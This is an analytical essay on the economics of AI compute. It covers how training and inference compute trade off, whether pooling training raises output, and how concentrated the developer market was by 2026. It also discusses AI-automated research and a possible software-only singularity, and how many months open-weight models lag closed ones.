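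Other estimates fall in a similar range. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in the game of Hex, using 10 times more compute for training can replace using about 15 times more to search for moves during play, which makes c about 1.2. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives figures equivalent to a c between 1 and 2, but it takes them from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so they aren't independent evidence.

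*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which includes models that reason before they answer. The paper compares groups of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the better-trained models reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the paper reports 1.4. Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If the weaker models were 3.2 times smaller, as Hoffmann's recipe implies for a tenth of the compute, they would need about 4.5 times the inference compute, and c would be about 0.7.

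Developers' budgets may also indicate the value of c. If output is I × T^c, the best split of a fixed compute budget gives training a share of c/(1 + c), a rule that Epoch AI derives in a slightly different form. The share is a third at c = 0.5, half at c = 1 and two thirds at c = 2. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which would suggest that c is near 1 if OpenAI chose well. But most research compute goes to experiments. If final training runs took about a tenth of it, as they did in 2024, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for inference as for final training, and the same rule would put c at about 0.1. Experiments also improve the final model, so 0.1 is surely too low, but the even split is weak evidence that c is near 1.

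The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same date, the larger trained with nine times the compute of the smaller. The larger model scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage was generally bigger on harder tests.

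Given this evidence, a c between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable assumption for a developer that is adding training compute, though c could be higher on hard tasks.

### Where the formula stops working

The derivation sets x equal to T, which replaces nearly all of the training compute with inference. No known technique comes close to that. Villalobos and Atkinson find that developers can usually trade about one order of magnitude of training compute for inference with a single technique, and two or three by combining techniques.

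Returns still increase despite this objection, because a short trade is enough. Suppose c is 1 and a developer has four units of each kind of compute. Halving training and doubling inference leaves output unchanged, so f(4, 4) equals f(2, 8). Output is linear in inference, so f(2, 8) is four times f(2, 2). Going from two units of each to four therefore quadruples output, and showing this only required trading away half of the training compute. The same step works from four to eight, and so on, as long as a short trade remains possible at the larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu prove a general version, in which the trade-off only has to hold while the ratio of training to inference stays within fixed limits.

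At some scale, even a short trade of more training compute for less compute per token stops working. Every task takes some minimum amount of compute, and Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a model can't produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. At c = 1, each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute per token tenfold, so a model that uses 10^12 FLOP per token would reach this floor after twelve such increases. Real models reach a limit much earlier, because a model that is too small can't learn rare and complex skills however much text it is trained on.

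Developers have already used some of the room to shrink models. According to Ruiloba Portilla, models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the optimal size under Hoffmann's scaling law. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) suggests that this makes sense. It counts the compute used for both training and repeated attempts at each problem, and finds that the best choice is a small model trained on far more text than usual.

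Returns to training therefore run out at different points for different tasks. Once a model does routine work reliably at very low cost, further training adds little to the amount of that work it can do. Harder tasks still benefit, and on some of them the formula understates the value of training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores stop rising once a model has used a certain number of tokens. If a model still can't do a task at that point, a developer can't make up for too little training compute with more inference.

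The assumption about copies fits work that splits into independent pieces, such as answering customers or checking many programs for security flaws. It fits a single research project less well, because some steps have to wait for others and many copies may try the same idea. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that if the best performance requires a lot of inference, each copy needs more compute, so a developer can run fewer at once. This lowers output at any given scale but doesn't remove the increasing returns, and it means developers can save more inference through better training.

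A company also has to sell what its models produce, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that prices may fall as output grows. If doubling compute quadruples output but halves the price, revenue only doubles, so the developer has constant returns in money. If the price falls further, revenue grows more slowly than compute. A government searching its own networks for flaws doesn't face this problem, although it would eventually run out of networks worth searching.

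Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a monopolist whose customers each start paying once a model is good enough for their purposes. Under their default assumption about how demand rises with quality, developers now spend more on training than would maximize profit. Current spending is optimal only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality and if developers don't run short of training data. The commercial case for larger training runs is therefore weaker than the formula for output suggests.

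### One project or several

Erdil and Besiroglu don't compare pooled compute with divided compute, but their formula makes the comparison easy. Suppose k projects each have an equal share of the compute, and share neither weights nor methods. Each one trains with T/k and runs its model with I/k, so it produces (1/k)^(1+c) of what a single pooled project would. All k projects together produce

k × (1/k)^(1+c) = k^(−c)

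of the pooled output.

| Separate projects | Combined output at c = 0.5 | Combined output at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 32% | 10% |

The whole loss comes from splitting the training compute. The separate projects have as much inference compute between them as the pooled project, but they use it to run worse models. If they train one model together and each runs it on its own chips, each project produces (I/k) × T^c. Their combined output is then I × T^c, the same as the pooled project's.

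Increasing returns are therefore a reason to pool training, but not inference. Two companies, or a group of mid-sized countries, could get the full benefit by jointly paying for one training run, sharing the weights and then competing for customers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a similar benefit without any agreement. This is a reason to have few training runs, and so perhaps few developers, but not to have few countries. The formula also doesn't depend on whether a training run uses one site or several linked ones.

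The percentages in the table probably overstate the loss from division. They are based on the assumptions that the projects would train similar models for the same tasks, although real developers may specialize, and that rivals learn nothing from one another. The formula also leaves out the compute that developers spend on experiments and the risk that a single project will choose a bad method when no competitor is trying a better one.

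The same arithmetic helps show what a leading country would gain from pooling. Suppose it has seven times its rival's compute, divided equally among five developers that share nothing, while the rival puts everything into one national project. At c = 1, the leader still does 7²/5 times as much AI work as its rival, or almost ten times as much. But each of its developers has only 1.4 times the rival's training compute, so its best model would be only slightly better. The leader therefore doesn't need to pool its training to do more AI work than its rival, though it might need to if what matters is having the best single model.

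### Fixed costs and the market in 2024

Even if c were zero, a large developer would still have economies of scale. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how they shape the market. It distinguishes the large fixed cost of pre-training from the smaller fixed cost of adapting a model to each use and the low cost of running it. Since one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, the developer can also spread the cost of pre-training over many kinds of product, which economists call economies of scope.

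Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could "tip", as markets for digital platforms did in the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to outlast the others, until the one or few that remained could charge monopoly prices. Foundation models have similar economies of scale, and users are also reluctant to switch between them. Network effects are weaker, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But AI has an additional feedback loop, because a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster.

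As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But better models also make the market larger. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

Their evidence from 2024 pointed to strong competition. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The leading model had only a 57.7% chance of being preferred to the fourth-ranked one.

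Korinek and Vipra cite many observers who said that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. Economic theory predicts this when companies sell nearly identical products, because each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others. But a developer that charges only what it costs to run its model never earns back the cost of training it. Such a market can last only while investors cover the losses, so the low prices did not rule out a later shake-out.

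### The market in 2026

Training has become much more expensive since then. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that such costs have historically grown about 3.1 times a year. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $3.8 billion in 2026. OpenAI's budget implies a similar figure. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research compute goes to final training runs, those runs will cost about $2.5 billion that year. A new competitor would also have to pay for experiments, so the cost of keeping up with OpenAI is closer to $25 billion a year.

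Anthropic's prospectus for its stock offering shows most clearly what a developer gets for such spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These costs are growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The table combines these figures with others from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The first-quarter amounts are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter amounts.

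| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 | 19% |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 | 11% |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. Its revenue now exceeds its whole compute bill, so the claim that prices barely cover running costs is no longer true of the company. The margins in the table leave out stock-based pay and some other costs. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion is mostly an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes it had issued to investors.

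These results don't yet prove that scale pays. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed seven compute contracts worth about $630 billion and can't cancel about 70% of that amount even if sales disappoint. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 looked much worse. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

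Revenue has become highly concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It cites an estimate of about $175 billion in June for the whole generative AI industry. Every other company devoted mainly to developing models, including xAI before SpaceX bought it, was below $1 billion a year at last report. xAI has since agreed to rent an entire data center to Anthropic for as much as $15 billion a year. Its rise in 2024 showed how quickly a rich newcomer could build a competitive model, but turning such a model into a business has been much harder.

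Compute is less concentrated than revenue, but it is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. The five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half. If the top two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

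This suggests a market with a few developers rather than one. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, counting sales through Microsoft. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, with revenue of about $65 billion a year in August 2026, compared with a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, Anthropic caught up after spending only about 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025, which should not have happened if size were decisive in this market.

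Some developers can also stay at the frontier without earning enough from AI to cover the cost. Google and Meta can fund their laboratories from other businesses, and each owns more AI compute than OpenAI rented at the end of 2025. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, yet common estimates put them only months behind. Many customers may also settle for cheaper models. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) treats the size of that demand, and the role of open-weight models in meeting it, as one of the main uncertainties about the market.

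The number of developers could still fall if research costs grow faster than revenue. As a rough illustration, suppose half of the $105 billion is left for research after the costs of serving customers and running the companies, and that staying at the frontier takes $25 billion a year. The market can then support two developers without outside money. That stays true if revenue and research costs both triple every year. But if revenue triples each year while research costs quadruple, after three years the market can't fully support even one developer, and the survivors would be companies with rich owners, patient investors or government backing.

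For the next few years, the most likely outcome is that two companies earn most of the revenue while parent companies or governments keep a few others competing. By the formula above, such a market produces much less than pooled training could. Competition alone is unlikely to make up the difference, because a developer with a better model has little reason to share its weights with the rivals who would gain most from them.

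## How larger compute budgets speed up research

Developers spend much of their compute looking for better training methods, and a developer with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of AI systems that do research. The comparison between pooled and divided compute left this out because it assumed that every project trains with the same methods. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so the biggest developers gain most from them even when everyone knows them. If these effects are strong, a developer with ten times the compute has more than ten times the effective compute.

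### Experiments

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so they train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the losses, and repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. Such tests are a large part of why final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Smaller developers can learn from what frontier developers release, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on experiments.

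AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, need to run experiments too. METR (2026) gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to four servers and ran more experiments than they needed. At the frontier, though, experiments can cost far more, because the effect of a pre-training method may show only after millions of dollars of training.

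More chips don't bring proportionally more discoveries if the number of researchers stays the same. Some historical evidence suggests that more compute still helps. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have some of the largest stocks of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But these companies also pay the highest salaries, so it is hard to tell how much of their record is due to compute. A shortage of compute can also encourage invention. DeepSeek found several ways to save compute, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money in a small training run than in a large one.

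### Methods that pay off more at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure the effect. Starting from a small modern Transformer, they swapped individual parts of the design and training procedure for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7, so the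 improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for methods the team didn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The team then looked for methods whose benefit depends on scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4. By contrast, when they replaced four newer components of the Transformer with the versions that early Transformers used, the rate at which loss fell with added compute barely changed, so the newer components save about the same share of compute at every size tested.

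The second scale-dependent change is the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text. The two recipes give similar results at small scale, but the difference grows as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from the published scaling laws instead of measuring it.

Extending both trends to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives these gains:

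| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. On that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

This matters for returns to scale because a developer with more compute gains more from the same discovery. In the paper's projections, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If one developer has ten times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the gap between them widens from 10 to 1 to about 22 to 1, measured in the compute that LSTMs would need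 to match them. In the MIT convergence model, better methods help every budget equally, so methods like the Transformer would slow the convergence it predicts.

The main weakness is that the models were small. The largest had 29 million weights, and the paper extends fitted curves that begin at 10^16 FLOP to about a million times as much compute. When the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents was varied by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but its total size is much less certain. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap with Transformers. The reconstructed total still differs from the original 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, though the original may be too high.

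These results also don't show that the next important method will favor large developers. In the paper's projections, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, have the same twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer at any scale. The same sequence of models therefore shows 63% annual progress when compared with an LSTM but none when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The analysis also stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models.

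Better data may matter more than any of this. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared pre-training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports that data explained more of the improvement than design did. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Small models have also improved a great deal. METR notes that, by some measures, the methods developed in the NanoGPT contest are 700 times as efficient as those used for GPT-2 in 2019. That figure covers later years and a heavily optimized contest entry, so it doesn't directly contradict the ablations, but it weakens the claim that nearly all progress needs large scale.

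Large experiments could still be more valuable if a method's performance depends on model size. If a method looks mediocre in a small model and excellent in a large one, a developer that can't afford the large test may discard it.

### AI systems that do research

The newest way to turn compute into better methods is to have AI systems do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks this inside one company, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the main results. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working without human help succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The kinds of tasks also changed, so the increases may simply reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over.

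AI agents' performance varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. People still do most of the planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, says that high-level planning made up only a small part of what agents did. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the company examined, but said that its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pre-training insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

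OpenAI's researchers now use a lot of compute this way. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, more than the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic, though the computing probably costs OpenAI less than its list prices. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a pace that can't continue for long. Another year of monthly doubling would take the median to almost $10 million a day.

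It is harder to establish whether this activity speeds up progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. But the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

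Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of AI capabilities began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. That change probably doesn't explain METR's result, because METR compared recent progress with a period that began in March 2024 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But another new training method could have had a similar effect, and outsiders can't check because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

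### How a fixed compute gap becomes a growing capability gap

Compute alone can have increasing returns in research if AI systems can replace the researchers. In the made-up laboratory, doubling only the chips multiplies output by about 1.5, because the number of researchers stays the same. If AI systems do the researchers' work, doubling the chips also doubles the research labor, and output grows to 2.3 times its original level.

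The improvements also feed back into research, because better software gets more work out of each chip. Let A be the amount of AI work that a developer gets from one chip, and let X be all the research it has done so far. METR notes that economists usually summarize the relation between the two with an elasticity, r, which means that 1% more cumulative research makes software about r% more efficient:

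A = X^r

If AI systems do all the research, the amount they add each year is proportional to A times the number of chips, C:

dX/dt = C × A = C × X^r

In this equation, C affects only the speed of progress. A developer with twice the chips goes through the same stages in half the time, whatever the value of r. But r determines how far apart the two developers are at any given date. The table shows software efficiency for two developers that start at 1, share no discoveries and never add chips. The smaller one's software initially improves at 50% a year, and the larger one's at 100% because it has twice the chips.

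| r | Year 2, smaller | Year 2, larger | Year 4, smaller | Year 4, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 1.25 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 3,125 |

The larger developer has twice as many chips throughout. In every row, the smaller developer reaches in year 4 the software efficiency that the larger one reached in year 2. At r = 0.5, the larger developer's software is 1.7 times as efficient as the smaller one's by year 4, and the ratio never passes 2. At r = 1, the ratio is 7.4 by year 4 and keeps growing. At r = 1.25, it is about 240 by year 4. The formula then gives the larger developer infinite efficiency in year 5, so it must stop applying before that point.

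These developers are far simpler than real ones. Real rivals learn from one another, which narrows the gap, and twice as many AI researchers would duplicate some of each other's work. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the benefits of AI-run research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and said the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

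### What could limit the loop

The strong version of this argument is called a software-only singularity. Ege Erdil, who helped derive the increasing returns from training and inference and now works at Google DeepMind, described it in a November 2026 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, compute is fixed and real-world data roughly fixed, but better AI systems use both more efficiently to build still better ones. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude and yields roughly ten years of progress in six months. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20% and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that developers will fully automate AI research in 2027.

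Erdil doesn't rule out the loop, but thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. One reason for doubt is that better software doesn't create more chips for experiments. If AI work and experiment compute each count for half of research, yearly research is proportional to (A × C)^0.5 × C^0.5. At r = 1.25, the larger developer's software advantage after four years then drops from about 240 times to 2.9 times, and runaway growth would require an r above 2. Believers in the loop can reply that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would restore some of the feedback.

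A bottleneck in experiments would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but a developer with twice the chips could still run twice as many experiments. Concentrating compute would therefore give a moderate research advantage if the bottleneck exists and a potentially enormous one if it doesn't.

Data is another constraint. Some critics argue that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into tasks and measurements that a model can learn from, and that people have to do much of this work. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures of success, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. Patel also argues that pre-training data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in other fields. This answer is reasonable for pre-training but less convincing for work whose quality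 takes months to judge, such as running a company.

Hardware may limit the loop too. If large gains from new methods appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, research on a fixed stock of chips will eventually run short of such gains. Limits on energy or chip supply would then slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Time is also a constraint, because a large training run can take months no matter how quickly AI systems plan it.

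### Which observations would separate the two views

The most useful test would be whether progress still accelerates when a developer's use of AI researchers grows but its compute for experiments doesn't. If it does, experiments aren't the main bottleneck. OpenAI's record can't settle this. eWeek reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August as agent use grew, but OpenAI's compute also grew substantially. METR's finding about Anthropic is somewhat better evidence for the loop, since it rules out faster growth in training compute, though not a larger budget for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish both the share of research that AI performs and how they allocate compute. A few years of these figures from several developers would allow a real comparison.

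METR's NanoGPT study provides a second test, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents at improving something. So far, agents tend to do better on small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly, but they run out of ideas sooner than people do. In July 2026, METR put the horizon at no more than $3,000, compared with a human cost of about $2,500 per 1% improvement. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. If agents stop running out of ideas before people do, they will remain more cost-effective at larger budgets and the horizon will disappear. METR says that if this happened across frontier research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. If the horizon instead stays small as models improve, the skeptics will have a stronger case.

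It also matters whether discoveries from small experiments keep working at full scale. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights, is an encouraging example. It was first developed for NanoGPT, and many developers have since adopted it. If most of what agents find in small models carries over, a fixed stock of chips can support a great deal of research, but if the gains often shrink or disappear in frontier runs, large experiments will remain the bottleneck.

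Kokotajlo's forecast is for 2027, so the rate of progress will soon help test it. A strong feedback loop should push METR's estimate of 1.9 well above 2 over the next year or two, including on tasks without clear answers. If agent use keeps rising while the rate of progress levels off, some other input is limiting research.

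## How far ahead the developers with the most compute are

Developers with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic have so far stayed within months of them. Epoch AI calculates that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one. This capability lead (how much earlier one country or developer reached a given level than another) is shorter than a tenfold shortage of compute should produce. Either developers with fewer chips have more compute than outsiders think, or they make up for the shortage in other ways, or they are further behind than their test scores suggest.

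### From test scores to months

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because new models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combines many benchmarks into one scale. It borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

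score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from known scores. It doesn't use compute or release dates, so any link between compute and the index comes from the scores.

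Epoch's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record is 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Epoch measures a gap in months by taking the follower's best model on a given day and finding the last date when the leader's best model was no better. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. The gap then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

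The estimated gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the rule for handling uncertainty in their scores. For open-weight models in early 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, counting a model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamples. The gap would have been six months if the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher.

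The forum post *General capability* argues that benchmark data can show which of two models is better but not by how much. Measuring a gap in months rather than points avoids this problem because it requires only the ranking and the release dates. But a gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. The ECI record rose by 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, so an 8-point gap equaled about five months. If progress were half as fast, the same 8 points would equal about ten months.

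Epoch AI finds that the correlation between individual benchmarks and the ECI ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, so two models with equal ECI scores can differ considerably on a particular skill. Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests, and those that release open weights seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open-weight models 4–6 months behind on the public ones but 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

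### The gaps since 2023

Every frontier model in Epoch's comparison of countries came from the United States. China's lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and it never fell below four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed, so the gap between the countries closely resembled the gap between open and closed models.

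Owning more compute isn't enough to produce a better model. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is among the largest owners of AI chips in the world and Moonshot is not.

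Other comparisons use different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and Raschka uses a related one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Two sources cover cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from hacking benchmarks.

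| Date | Gap between open-weight and closed models | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | ECI | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | ECI | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis index | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| July 2026 | 4–7 months | Hacking tasks | AISI |
| September 2026 | 4.4 months | Time horizon | Mozilla |
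| September 2026 | About 7 months | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | 6–7 months | Cyber ECI | Barry |
| December 2026 | 3.1 months | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka |

The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later. Gaps measured at release are therefore shorter than gaps averaged over every day.

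The estimated gap also depends on the test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend line on one Artificial Analysis index until the gap reached zero on that date. Dborin then repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks, and the average gap stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the gap on 3 December was 93 days, so the single trend line had been misleading.

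In cybersecurity, the gap was larger on longer tasks. On 70 short tasks set by AISI, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

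AISI had found a gap of 6–10 months for models from most of 2025, so by its measure the gap narrowed. Barry's 6–7 months in October came from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap widened again. However, at the time of the comparison with GLM-5.2, no open-weight model had yet matched the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

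It is also hard to say what a lead of a few months means in practice. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so an 8-point gap would mean the leader's models can handle tasks about three times as long. Mozilla's fit to METR's data gives a ratio of only 1.74.

### How many months a compute shortage should cost

The following conversion from compute to months is an original calculation, not a published estimate. Suppose that two developers have equally good methods but one trains with s times less compute, and that the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The frontier then passed the smaller developer's current level this many months ago:

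months = 12 × ln(s) / ln(g)

In the MIT comparison of fixed and growing budgets, the growing developer's effective compute rises about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth as much effective compute would be 12 × ln(10) / ln(14), or about 10.5, months behind.

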